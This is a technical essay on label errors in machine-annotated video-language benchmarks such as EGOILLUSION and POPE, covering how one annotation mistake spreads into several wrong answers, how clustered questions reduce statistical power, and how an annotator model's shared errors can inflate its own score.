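Shen, Song and colleagues (2026) have since tested newer models. Their *EgoActionBench* ran 20 models and systems on 1,407 short clips of people working with their hands. The model has to find each action, identify which hand performs it and describe it in enough detail to distinguish stirring with a spoon from stirring with chopsticks. The models' mistakes included missing short actions, merging separate ones and naming the wrong hand. A vision-language model drafted the answer key, and people corrected and verified it against the original video. The test covers hand actions, so it doesn't measure how well a model would list background objects, such as those on a counter.

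People also disagree about what such videos show. In *Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Capture Both Hand- and Object-Centric Cues?*, Tateno, Stergiou and colleagues (2026) showed kitchen clips to 18 people, named the object and asked them to pick the right verb from ten. The participants' choices matched the existing label 73.6% of the time. In *Predict, Then Retrieve* (2026), a benchmark whose object states come from a vision-language model, five people judged the same 500 items. Their agreement was 0.76 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper calls this figure optimistic because "correct" was by far the most common verdict.

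*EgoWitness* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise particular objects and remember where they appeared. The main recordings follow six people who shared a house for a week. One type of question shows two pictures and asks whether they contain the same object, two objects of the same kind or objects of different kinds. Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 74.17% of these right, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 70.00% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 62.50%. Guessing would get 33.33%. A similar problem arises when an enrichment pipeline has to determine whether two sightings of a cup show the same cup.

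The three models scored 73.56%, 70.00% and 58.79% over all the week-long questions. They did worst on questions about who last saw an object, where the top model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 34.17% and guessing would score 25%. This is largely a search problem, since each model received at most 32 frames and could not retrieve more. Listing the objects in one short clip is an easier task.

The three models still report false sightings and omit real ones. Some questions ask which of two people saw an object, and 89% of the wrong answers named someone who had not seen it. Others ask in which periods an object appeared, and 56% of the wrong answers left out a period when it did appear.

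It is hard to quantify how far the gap has closed since GPT-4o, partly because EgoWitness did not test that model. Tateno, Stergiou and colleagues report new STATUS Bench results, but only for three small video models, which scored between 48.4% and 50.7% on state identification and image retrieval, no better than guessing. Gemini 4 Argon scored 74.17% at comparing pictures of objects, which is about one wrong answer in four, but the task differs too much from STATUS Bench to compare the score directly with GPT-4o's. Better models help with new benchmarks, but the labels that GPT-4o contributed to EGOILLUSION will stay the same unless someone corrects them.

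### The annotator's extra information

A model with low test scores may still be a good annotator. A tested model gets the video and a question. An annotator model also gets a human narration that names the handled object and describes the action, and it often gets frames from the right few seconds. It may therefore label a video more accurately than it, or any similar model, could answer questions from the video alone. Ukai and colleagues rely on this argument. GPT-4o did poorly on object states in their own test, but they used it to label STATUS Train, and they credit the narrations and the larger number of frames for the quality of the result.

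There is good evidence that extra information helps. In the clearest case, Fang and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the written record of other models' search through the recordings for relevant moments. Its accuracy rose from 58.79% to 74.85%, although it received no further video. Nguyen and colleagues' experience with GPT-4V's ambiguous captions also suggests that extra information helps, though they give no figures for the difference.

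MOSCATO's results are more mixed. They allow a comparison between the pipeline, which had the human action labels, and two systems that had only the video. These are CLIP, with no special training, and a network that Zameni and colleagues trained on the pipeline's labels for other videos.

| Test videos | CLIP, video only (F1) | GPT-4o pipeline, with action labels (F1) | Trained network, video only (F1) |
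|---|---|---|---|
| EgoPER | 27.11 | 38.39 | 52.83 |
| CMU | 12.15 | 17.96 | 35.61 |
| EGTEA | 5.97 | 11.38 | 8.04 |

The pipeline beat CLIP on all three collections, as the argument predicts. But on two of them the trained network did much better than the pipeline, although it had learned from the pipeline's labels and had no human action labels for the test videos. Training on many imperfect examples can average out some of their errors. The network also had a small scoring advantage, because its F1 is the best over several cut-off values. Even so, extra information does not guarantee that an annotator model will be more accurate than the models it helps to test. Using the pipeline's labels as the answer key for the EgoPER videos would have counted some of the network's correct answers as errors.

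The argument works best when the model is adding states that the narrated action changes. If the narrator wrote that the wearer closed the rice cooker, the cooker is closed afterwards and the model hardly needs the frames, whereas a tested model has to see the lid come down. The narration helps less with degree, since "opens the door" fits a door that is ajar as well as one that is wide open, and GPT-4o did badly on slight differences of this kind in STATUS Bench.

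Naming other details of handled objects depends much more on the picture. The narration "#C picks up the detergent" identifies the bottle but doesn't indicate how full it is. In the rice-cooker video, by contrast, the narration made a spoon a likely guess whether or not one was in the frame.

For background objects, the narration gives the enriching model little beyond the type of room. "#C rinses the cup" is equally true in a kitchen with or without a toaster. The narration may even do harm by prompting the model to list what kitchens usually contain. The model still benefits from working on one short clip at a time, while a tested model may have to spread a limited number of frames over a long video. Short clips make the right frame easier to find, but they don't make the model better at recognising a half-hidden object in that frame.

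Narrations also imply some sounds but not others. A narration that says the wearer turns on the tap strongly implies running water, but doesn't show whether the microphone picked it up. It gives no clue to a radio in the next room or the hum of a fridge. None of the scores above covers sound, and Nguyen and colleagues list the lack of audio among OSCaR's limitations.

EGOILLUSION uses its annotator models for background objects and sounds, the two kinds of detail for which the narration helps least. Its questions about absent objects are even harder to label correctly, because the answers depend on every frame of the video. If no one has marked an object in a frame, EgoWitness does not treat that as evidence that the object is absent, and it requires a review of the whole interval before a question can depend on the object's absence. GPT-4o's lists for EGOILLUSION come from sampled frames,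 so a person still has to do that review.

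## How one labelling mistake becomes several wrong answers

EGOILLUSION's question writers worked from event lists, which give the camera wearer's actions in time order, and object lists, which name the objects in those events. Seth and colleagues print the writers' guidelines in an appendix, so readers can trace a mistake from a list into the answer key.

### Rules for "yes" and "no"

For a question about an object, the writer works out the likely setting from the object list and picks at least two objects from that list. The writer then asks about an event involving each one, with "yes" as the listed answer. For the matching "no" question, the writer keeps the action but swaps the object for a plausible one that is not on the list. In the invented washing-up clip, the listed answer is "yes" for "Did the person rinse the cup?" and "no" for "Did the person rinse the saucepan?"

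Open-ended questions use the same swap. The writer asks how, why or where something happened. If no event involves the new object, the correct answer is that the person did not perform the action. One printed example is "How did the person collect the nail?"

The six tasks use different lists:

| Task | Questions | What the writer works from | How a "no" answer arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual object identification | 2,000 | Event list and object list, sometimes with a description of the activity | The writer swaps in a plausible unlisted object |
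| Episodic information reasoning (open-ended) | 1,000 | Event list and object list | The same swap; the correct answer denies the action |
| Temporal reasoning | 2,000 | Event list | The writer puts two events in the wrong order |
| Object state change detection | 1,000 | Event list | The wearer left an action incomplete |
| Hand-object interaction | 1,000 | Event list | The writer changes the action to a contrasting one |
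| Audio event recognition | 1,000 | Event list and a description of the scene | The writer picks a plausible sound that is not in the video |

So 3,000 of the 8,000 questions depend on an object list and 4,000 on the event list alone. Event lists describe what the wearer did, so they presumably come from the human narrations. Answers based on them can still be wrong, because the rules sometimes fail. In the guidelines' example of a contrasting action, "C walks towards the fridge" becomes "C walks away from the fridge". Someone who fetches milk does both, so "no" is the wrong answer when the question asks whether C walks away. The event lists also contain only "unique events". If that means a repeated action is listed once, and someone turns on the tap both before and after rinsing a cup, the list will include only one of those two actions, and a question about the order could have two right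 answers.

Even a complete object list does not prevent such mistakes. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) includes 600 questions about computer-generated scenes that have a record of every object and its position. A program wrote the questions and answers from that record. A check against the same record flagged 138 of the questions, or 23%. Of these, 21 had an answer that contradicted the scene, 93 referred to an object that was not unique, and 24 had more than one correct answer.

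### How much of the answer key depends on a model

Seth and colleagues leave this unclear in three places. The first is the object list, which the guidelines define as the "unique objects present in the events". If the events are the original narrations, the list contains only objects a human narrator mentioned, without the background objects GPT-4o added. If they are the enriched narrations, which the writers also received, the list includes those background objects. Each event also has a shorter list of objects "involved in the action", which fits the original narrations better.

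The main text and the appendix give conflicting descriptions of the hand-object interaction task. In the main text, the writer replaces the handled object with one that GPT-4o listed as non-active. In the appendix, the writer has no object list and changes the action instead, for example from picking something up to throwing it.

For the audio task, the guidelines mention an event list and a "visual caption" but not the sounds Qwen2-Audio named. It is unclear whether a person or a model wrote the caption.

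Depending on the answers, the number of questions that draw on machine output could be close to zero or as high as 5,000. The writers also had the videos, so they could have caught mistakes in any of these lists.

### Missed and invented objects

Take GPT-4o's faulty list for the washing-up clip, which left out the microwave and included a toaster that was not there. The damage depends on what the writer asks:

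| Question | Listed answer | Correct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a microwave? | No | Yes | Label error |
| Did the person open the microwave? | No | No | No harm |
| Is there a toaster? | Yes | No | Label error |
| Did the person rinse the toaster? | No | No | Right answer, false distractor |

The toaster in the last row is a false distractor because there is no toaster in the video. A non-active object should be in view, where it might lead a model to answer "yes". Without one, the question is probably easier than the writer intended.

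The printed examples of visual object identification all ask what the person did, so a missed background object usually won't make a "no" answer wrong. The exception is an object that the wearer handled but the narrator left out, such as the tool in the rice-cooker video. Under the rules, the answer to "Did the person stir the rice with a spoon?" would be "no", which could be wrong.

Seth and colleagues give a possible example of this. The listed answer to "Did the person wipe the oil tank with the piece of sponge?" is "no", so they count Gemini 1.5 Pro's "yes" as a failure. The model described the person picking up a piece of sponge and wiping the tank with it. It may have made this up, or the narrator may have used another word for the sponge, and we would have to watch the video to find out.

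The audio questions are more vulnerable to missing labels. "Did you hear the sound of birds chirping" is about presence, so a "no" is wrong if there was faint birdsong that nobody listed, whatever the wearer was doing. The open-ended questions are partly about presence too, because the judge model is prompted to check whether a response implies that the object is there.

Suppose a clip contains 20 kinds of object, and a model lists 17 of them plus one that it invented. That is a good list, with a precision of 94% (17 of 18) and a recall of 85% (17 of 20). To write presence questions whose answer is "no", a writer thinks of 30 plausible objects that are not on the list, including the three the model missed. If the writer picks from these at random, 10% of the "no" answers will be wrong. The "yes" questions come from the 18 listed objects, one of which is not in the clip, so 5.6% of those answers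 will be wrong. With equal numbers of each, a model being tested that never made a mistake would score about 92%.

The 10% depends on both recall and the pool of objects the writer picks from. If the writer picked from 300 unlisted items, including bicycles and tractors, the same three missed objects would make only 1% of the "no" answers wrong. Requiring new objects to be plausible removes the tractors from the pool but keeps the microwave. This makes the questions harder for the tested models and the labels less reliable.

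### When "not listed" does not mean "not there"

POPE, a widely used hallucination test for photographs, shows how often this happens. Its questions take the form "Is there a … in the image?" and cover 500 pictures from MSCOCO, a collection in which people marked objects from 80 categories. Each picture has three "yes" questions about marked objects and three "no" questions about unmarked ones. The "no" questions come in three versions, which use random objects, objects common across the collection, or, in the "adversarial" version, objects that often appear alongside those in the picture.

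The annotators were supposed to mark all 80 categories in every picture, so an unmarked object should be absent. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel every picture and agree on each answer:

| POPE's answer | Wrong (%) | Ambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| No, random objects | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| No, common objects | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| No, adversarial objects | 2.2 | 7.3 |

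The wrong "no" answers involve people in the background or behind glass, chairs hidden by a tennis player, and a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. As in the worked example, they are rarer when the object is chosen at random than when it is likely to be there, but the overall rate of 1.7% is much lower than 10%. MSCOCO's annotators searched still pictures for a fixed set of categories, whereas GPT-4o listed whatever it recognised in frames sampled from a video. The rate for EGOILLUSION's lists could therefore well be higher, but how much higher can't be determined from RePOPE.

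Wrong "yes" labels were over five times as common as wrong "no" labels. Annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. A model that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. When Neuhaus and Hein corrected the labels, about 139 questions changed from "yes" to "no", and in the version with random objects, most models' count of false "yes" answers almost doubled.

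The corrections also changed the ranking of the 17 models by average F1. InternVL2.5-26B, which answered "yes" to 54% of POPE's questions, fell from first place to tenth. InternVL2.5-78B, a larger model from the same family, answered "yes" to 44% and rose from twelfth to second. Under POPE's original labels, many of the larger model's correct "no" answers had counted as missed objects.

Label errors matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) tested a system that often answers after a single look at the picture. Of these answers, 234 were wrong according to POPE's labels. With RePOPE's labels, 137 of the 234 were correct, 41 concerned ambiguous cases, and 56 were still wrong.

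Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, found a similar problem outside MSCOCO. In their hardest tests, 80% of the questions ask about an absent object that the scene suggests. They had Claude Opus 5.5 check items that at least 27 of 30 models had answered against the label. Leaving out the items it flagged cut the average error of 21 models from 28.7% to 19.2% on OpenImages pictures and from 26.4% to 20.4% on Objects365, but only from 7.8% to 6.9% on MSCOCO. Part of the drop is automatic, since the audit covered only items that most models seemed to get wrong. It could not find wrong labels that most of the models agreed with.

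People miss many objects even when their only task is to find them. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had MSCOCO's 5,000 validation pictures labelled again, with three rounds of searching for each category. The number of marked objects rose 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487, mainly because of small, partly hidden or crowded ones. Experts who examined a sample found that the new labels still lacked 6.1% of the visible objects, compared with 13.1% for the old ones.

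A 40% increase is compatible with RePOPE's 1.7% because a missed object makes the answer to a presence question wrong only if it is the sole example of its kind in the image. If the annotators marked ten people in a crowd and overlooked five, the answer to "Is there a person in the image?" is still "yes". Penquitt and colleagues also found that the ranking of object-detection models stayed largely stable under the new labels, unlike the F1 ranking in RePOPE.

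Some benchmarks have very few wrong "no" labels. In *PVFH-Bench* (2026), which tests whether a question's premise can make a model report things that aren't there, people checked a sample of 200 items against the full pictures and confirmed 99.1% of the labels for absent objects and 95.3% of those for present ones. As in RePOPE, labels for present objects were wrong more often.

### A collision that never happened

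In these examples, each wrong label spoils one or two questions. A mistake spreads further when a model first describes the whole video and every question then comes from that description. One track of the 2026 AI City Challenge, a traffic video analysis competition, worked this way. Kulkarni, whose entry came first on one of the track's leaderboards, inspected the official training data before using it (*Reason or Recite*, 2026).

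The data consists of 44,040 machine-made annotations on 3,670 videos from fixed traffic cameras. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a caption and a structured description of events for each video. Gemma-4, another Google model, turned these into questions, answers and written reasoning. For 910 of the videos, the models also had earlier human annotations as context.

Every video has twelve annotations. Four are yes/no items, two of them with an explanation, and the other eight include multiple-choice questions, a summary, the time of the event and its cause. In a small sample that Kulkarni checked by hand, one family of questions was based on a collision that never occurs in the video. Anyone who asked when it happened or why would get an invented answer. The answers agree with one another because they have the same source, so comparing them would not expose the mistake.

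Kulkarni does not estimate how many videos have such errors, but automated checks of the full set found that 46.1% of the reasoning for "no" answers cites no moment in the video, even though ruling out an event requires watching the whole video. In about a tenth of the scene descriptions, the reasoning cites the "ground truth", a "provided description" or similar notes, which a model trained on the data will not have.

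The false collision was in the training data. The test on the same leaderboard has 960 annotations on 80 other clips, and people verified its answers.

### Why grouped errors count for more

The test's 960 annotations also come in groups of twelve. If a clip is dark, or its event description is wrong, the answers about it tend to fail together. The test then contains less information than 960 questions on 960 separate clips. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

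design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of questions per video, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results for one video are. It is 0 if two questions about the same video are no more likely to have the same result than two questions about different videos, and 1 if all the questions about a video always have the same result. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

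With m = 12 and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.5 = 6.5, so the 960 questions are equivalent to about 148 independent ones. For a model that gets 80% right, the 95% margin of error grows from 2.5 percentage points to about 6.5. The equivalent number of independent questions depends heavily on ρ. It would be 457 if ρ were 0.1, and 80, one for each clip, if ρ were 1.

The same arithmetic applies to label errors. If a pipeline gets 5% of its labels wrong on average and the errors are independent, the share of wrong labels in a test of this size will typically differ from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points. If each error instead spoils all twelve labels for a clip, the typical difference is 2.4 points, so one test might have hardly any wrong labels while another, built in the same way, has twice the average.

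EGOILLUSION has 8,000 questions, nearly six per video. If ρ were again 0.5 and the questions were evenly spread across the videos, they would be equivalent to about 2,400 independent questions, and the margin of error for a score near 59% would grow from 1.1 points to 2. The top four models' average scores lie between 58.7% and 59.4%. Comparing models question by question can detect smaller differences than these margins suggest, but a ranking based on a 0.7-point gap is still fragile.

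### Inherited and repaired errors

Mistakes can also pass from one dataset to the next. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, reappear unchanged in later benchmarks. Sometimes many machine-generated variants repeat the same wrong answer.

Translating a benchmark can multiply a labelling mistake. In *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models*, Baiamonte, Fano and colleagues (2026) translated POPE into French, German, Italian and Spanish, bringing the total to 45,000 items including the English ones. POPE's three versions share their "yes" questions, so a single scooter mislabelled as a motorcycle can lead to fifteen wrong answers, three in each of five languages, unless someone corrects the label first.

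But a model can also repair an inherited error if it has access to the original picture. Baiamonte and colleagues built their training data from spoken descriptions of photographs. Speech-recognition software transcribed the descriptions, and Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, then rewrote each one using both the transcript and the photograph. In one photograph, a builder's shirt shows a company name that the transcript gave as "Haussmann Supply". Qwen3-VL read the shirt and wrote "HOSMER SUPPLY".

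Kulkarni's project also had a model rewrite existing annotations with the video available, but this model could replace only the reasoning. It had to keep the official answer, so that it couldn't change labels unnoticed. An annotation based on the false collision therefore kept its wrong answer, and the model had to write a new, longer argument for it.

Baiamonte and colleagues also limited their model. When it rewrote a description, it could use the picture to check or clarify what the speaker had mentioned, but not to add anything new. This protects the text from invented objects, but any object the speaker missed stays missing. The English texts also became 30–40% shorter because the model tended to leave out secondary details, and background objects are often secondary.

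Two reviewers per language judged the content of the rewritten descriptions correct in 79% of cases for French, 83% for English and 97% for Spanish. Some of the errors came from the transcripts, but the rewriting introduced others, such as plausible details that the picture did not support. In a related set of questions and answers, about 40% of the model's answers to counting questions were wrong, and annotators who could see the pictures corrected them by hand.

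## When the model that made the labels also takes the test

A label error lowers the score of a model that answers the question correctly and raises the score of a model that makes the same mistake as the answer key. The annotator model is the most likely to repeat the mistake. If GPT-4o mistakes a bar of soap for a sponge while listing the objects in a clip, it may do so again during the test, and the key will then count its wrong answer as right. Shared errors are mistakes that two models, or one model in two roles, make in the same way on the same items. They can inflate a model's score on a benchmark it helped to make, and the size of that inflation is the model's self-bias.

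### The arithmetic for yes/no questions

Three numbers determine a model's score on a yes/no test:

- e is the share of labels that are wrong.
- t is the share of questions the tested model really gets wrong, judged against the video.
- s is the chance that the model is wrong on a question whose label is wrong.

The scoring program counts an answer as correct when it matches the label. With only two possible answers, they match when both are right and also when both are wrong. Both are wrong on a share es of the questions. To find the share on which both are right, take all the questions, subtract the wrong labels (e) and the wrong answers (t), and add back es, because the subtraction removed those questions twice. This gives 1 − e − t + es. Adding the two shares together gives

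measured accuracy = 1 − e − t + 2es

Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, and two models each get 20% of the questions wrong. Their true accuracy is 80%. One model's errors have nothing to do with the errors in the key, so it fails on 20% of the mislabelled questions, just as it does elsewhere (s = 0.2). The other is the annotator model, which repeats its mistake on 90% of them (s = 0.9). Out of 100 questions, the results are:

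| | Independent errors (s = 0.2) | Annotator model (s = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and label both right | 72 | 79 |
| Answer and label both wrong | 2 | 9 |
| Only the label wrong | 8 | 1 |
| Only the answer wrong | 18 | 11 |
| Measured accuracy | 74% | 88% |

The annotator model scores 88%, 14 points more than an equally accurate competitor. A more accurate model, with independent errors on only 10% of the questions, would score 82%, still less than the annotator model. A perfect model would score only 90%.

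Measured accuracy minus true accuracy, 1 − t, equals e(2s − 1). Label errors therefore raise a model's score if it repeats more than half of them and lower it if it repeats fewer. The scores of two equally accurate models differ by 2e times the difference in s. If only 3% of the labels were wrong, the scores of the two models in the example would still differ by 4.2 points.

Multiple-choice questions weaken the effect, because a wrong label and a wrong test answer may differ. If r is the chance that they are the same, the formula becomes 1 − e − t + es(1 + r). On a yes/no question, r is always 1. With four options and wrong answers picked at random, r is one third, and the annotator model in the example would score 82% instead of 88%. The yes/no format that EGOILLUSION mostly uses is therefore the most exposed to shared errors.

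The value of 0.9 for s is only an assumption. A model that labels a video from a few still frames may detect something different when it later receives the whole video and a question. Experiments are needed to measure how often models repeat their labelling mistakes.

### Seven models on their own tests

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven language models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, with answer keys. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model took all the tests, along with two established tests made by people, MATH and MMLU-Pro.

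A model may score well on its own test only because the test is easy. Yuan and colleagues therefore divide its score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test. They define self-bias as this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on the human-made test. If a model scores 66% on its own test and the reference models average 60%, the ratio is 1.10. If it matches their average on the human-made test, that ratio is 1.00, and its self-bias is 0.10.

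The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. These figures are differences between ratios, not percentage points. On a test where the reference models average 60%, they would amount to about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

Yuan and colleagues then looked for the source of the advantage by changing one part of the test at a time:

| What the model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
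|---|---|---|
| Only the wording of human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Only the content of the questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Only the labels for human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| The whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The labels account for 67% of the sum of the three components in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The components overlap, since they add up to more than the bias of the whole test, but the labels alone produced nearly all of that bias. This matters for enriched narrations because EGOILLUSION was built in a similar way, with people writing the questions and a model supplying some of the material behind the answers.

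A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, classified 12.3% of the labels in the mathematics tests as wrong, so a label error rate of 10% is plausible for unchecked machine labels. The team also used o3-mini instead of human annotators to measure the effect of question content, so that component is less certain than the one for labels.

The human-made tests are an imperfect baseline too. Some models did relatively worse on nearly all the machine-made tests than on MATH or MMLU-Pro, and Yuan and colleagues found statistical signs that these models had been trained on the human-made questions. Training on those questions would raise the models' ratio on the human-made test and make their self-bias look smaller than it is.

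### A proof, and its limits

Yuan and colleagues also prove that self-labelling helps on average. Suppose model i gives answer y to a question with probability p_i(y), and draws both its label and its later answer from those probabilities. It then matches its own label with probability Σ p_i(y)², summed over the possible answers. For a group of T models, the average of this figure exceeds the match rate with a label from a randomly chosen member of the group by

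(1 / 2T²) × Σ (p_i(y) − p_j(y))²

where the sum runs over all pairs of models and all answers. Squares cannot be negative, so the advantage is at least zero, and it is exactly zero only if all the models give each answer with the same probability.

If one model answers "yes" 90% of the time and another 30%, they match their own labels 82% and 58% of the time, an average of 70%. If each label instead comes from one of the two models at random, the average match rate falls to 52%. This calculation doesn't use the true answers, so a model gains from being consistent with itself whether or not it is right.

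The proof applies to the group's average, not to every member. A model that answers "yes" 60% of the time matches its own labels 52% of the time but the 90% model's labels 58% of the time. The proof also assumes that the model labels and answers from the same input. For EGOILLUSION, GPT-4o listed objects in sampled frames and later answered questions about a video, so its two sets of probabilities could differ considerably.

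### Writing the test and marking it

A model can also favour itself when it acts as the judge. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, separated this effect from that of writing the test. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, and most of their experiments tested translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. Each model wrote 200 texts per language, all three translated them, and the model that had written the texts scored the translations.

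The team converted the scores into ranks, with 1 as the best. A model's bias is its average rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two models' benchmarks, so a negative bias means that the model ranks better on its own benchmark. To isolate the effect of writing the texts, the team also did the scoring with MetricX-QE, a separate program for rating translations.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
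|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on its own benchmark | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| Rank on the other two benchmarks | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.67 |
| Bias as author and judge | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |
| Bias as author only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |

Each of the three models came first on the benchmark it wrote, although at most one can be the best translator. The bias was larger for all three when the model that wrote the benchmark also judged, and Claude Opus 4's bias was about six times as large.

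When people wrote the texts and the models only judged, the models still favoured their own translations into English, with biases of −0.30, −0.44 and −0.30. GPT-4.1's bias was larger when it only judged than when it filled both roles, though the averages may cover different languages. Judging clearly contributes to the bias, but the combined bias is not simply the sum of the two roles' effects.

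Xu and colleagues have no human ranking of these translations, so they use the other two models' rankings as the reference. Their figures therefore show how much more a model favours its own translations than the other two models do, and those two may also be wrong. The results for test-writing are more reliable because MetricX-QE is unrelated to the three models.

Xu and colleagues trace much of the bias to repetitive text. A model repeats a few patterns of its own in languages it handles badly, and it then translates those patterns better than its competitors do. More than a fifth of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba repeated the same phrases many times. The bias from writing the test shrank when the researchers kept only the most varied texts. It was also small when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. Gemini showed no bias on Kurdish.

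Another experiment used open-ended chatbot prompts. Xu and colleagues describe the bias as near zero in English and Korean. This is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 had a bias of about −0.21 in both languages, roughly the same as in Bemba.

Both studies used text, so neither measured self-bias on video. If the link between bias and low ability also holds for pictures, self-bias should be largest where the annotator model is worst at visual recognition. For GPT-4o, that would include small differences in object state, which it often got wrong in STATUS Bench.

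### Different models, same mistakes

Using a different annotator model avoids self-bias in the narrow sense, but it makes the test fair only if different models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using hundreds of language models' published answers to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

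*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) reports the same measure for three vision-language models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about pictures. The paper estimates the chance level by shuffling the answers across questions.

| Test | Models | Same wrong option, when both are wrong | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard (Kim and colleagues) | 71 | 60% | 33% |
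| HuggingFace leaderboard (Kim and colleagues) | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| MMStar (Degtiarev and colleagues) | 3 | 64–74% | 26–27% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models built on the same architecture. More accurate pairs of models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when the two came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

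Newer work shows the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key and scored the other models against it. Models less accurate than the one that supplied the key scored too high, because the errors they shared with it were marked correct. More accurate models scored too low, because they lost points wherever they were right and the key was wrong. Models from the same company as the one that supplied the key often gained the most. Plizzari and colleagues avoided the most obvious conflict by testing Gemini 1.5 Flash instead of Gemini 1.5 Pro,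 which had written their questions, but models from the same family may still share many errors.

Some of the apparent agreement on wrong answers comes from errors in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro on which all 37 tested models were marked wrong. All 37 chose the same option on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. The models may share a misconception, or they may be right and the key wrong. When the key is wrong, counting their matching answers as shared errors makes the models' mistakes look more alike than they are.

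These percentages also measure r, the chance that two wrong answers are the same, rather than s, the chance that a model is wrong where the label is wrong. Two wrong answers to a yes/no question are always the same, so only s matters for those questions. Evidence on s has to come from studies that compare errors item by item.

Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) come closer to this in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* They combined four language models with five prompts to make 20 machine annotators, which labeled each of 2,459 replies to YouTube videos as rational or not. Most of the annotators agreed with human coders on about 85% of the replies.

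If each machine annotator's errors had been random, at least 13 of the 20 would have agreed with the human coders on nearly every reply, but this happened on only about 80% of them. On all but the easiest fifth of the replies, the simulation that fitted best started from the machine annotators' majority answer and added random errors. On those replies, the machine annotators agreed more with one another than with people. Rationality is a matter of judgement, so some of the difference may come from how the models interpreted the definition. Whether there is a kettle on the counter is less open to interpretation, but a half-hidden kettle could still mislead several models in the same way.

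If every tested model repeated 90% of the label errors in the earlier example, each would score 8 points above its true accuracy, but none would gain an advantage over the others. A new model that did not share their errors would look worse than it was. Self-bias depends on how much more often the annotator model repeats the errors than its competitors do.

### Do label errors affect all models equally?

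In *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) argue that errors in machine-written reference answers "affect all models equally and therefore do not distort rankings". OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini wrote the reference answers to the benchmark's 57,750 engineering questions.

The argument is sound if errors are independent. In that case s equals t, and the formula becomes

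measured accuracy = 1 − e − t(1 − 2e)

If the tested models don't share the labels' errors and fewer than half the labels are wrong, a model with more errors gets a lower score. With 10% wrong labels, the gaps between models shrink to 80% of their true size, but the order stays the same. When a model does share the labels' errors, the ranking can be wrong. In the earlier example, the annotator model scored 88%, while a model with half as many errors scored 82%.

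In ERI, GPT-5 came first with an average mark of 4.48 out of 5, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31. OpenAI made GPT-5, as well as the generator and one of the three judge models, GPT-4.1 Mini. Naser and colleagues write that the generator, the tested models and the judges "share no training pipeline", but Kim and colleagues' results give reason to expect the OpenAI models to share some errors.

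Naser and colleagues have evidence against bias in the judging. The ranking was the same whichever judge they used, including those from Anthropic and Mistral. But all the judges compared the responses with the same reference answers, which GPT-5 Mini wrote. If a reference answer was wrong and GPT-5 made the same mistake, an impartial judge could still give GPT-5 a high mark.

The same problem affects their estimate of how many reference answers are wrong. They found that the three strongest models all did badly on 1.7% of the questions, and they treat this figure as an upper bound on the risk of invented answers. But a strong model that repeats a reference answer's mistake will do well on that question, so the search will miss it. The 1.7% is therefore a limit only for errors that none of the three models repeats. Still, GPT-5 may have come first because it is the best of the seven models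 at engineering, and its lead over the much smaller models is too large for a few shared errors to explain.

### A test with almost no family advantage

The best case against self-bias comes from ATAD, the test-generation method in *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). In most of its questions, a model has to find something that does not belong in a text, such as a sentence that contradicts the others. One model writes a question, another checks that it is clear and fair, and a third tries to solve it. If the third model succeeds, the first makes the question harder.

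GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.3 70B were each used in all three roles to make a 700-question test. Twelve models then took the four tests. None of the four generators came first on its own test, whereas every model did in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

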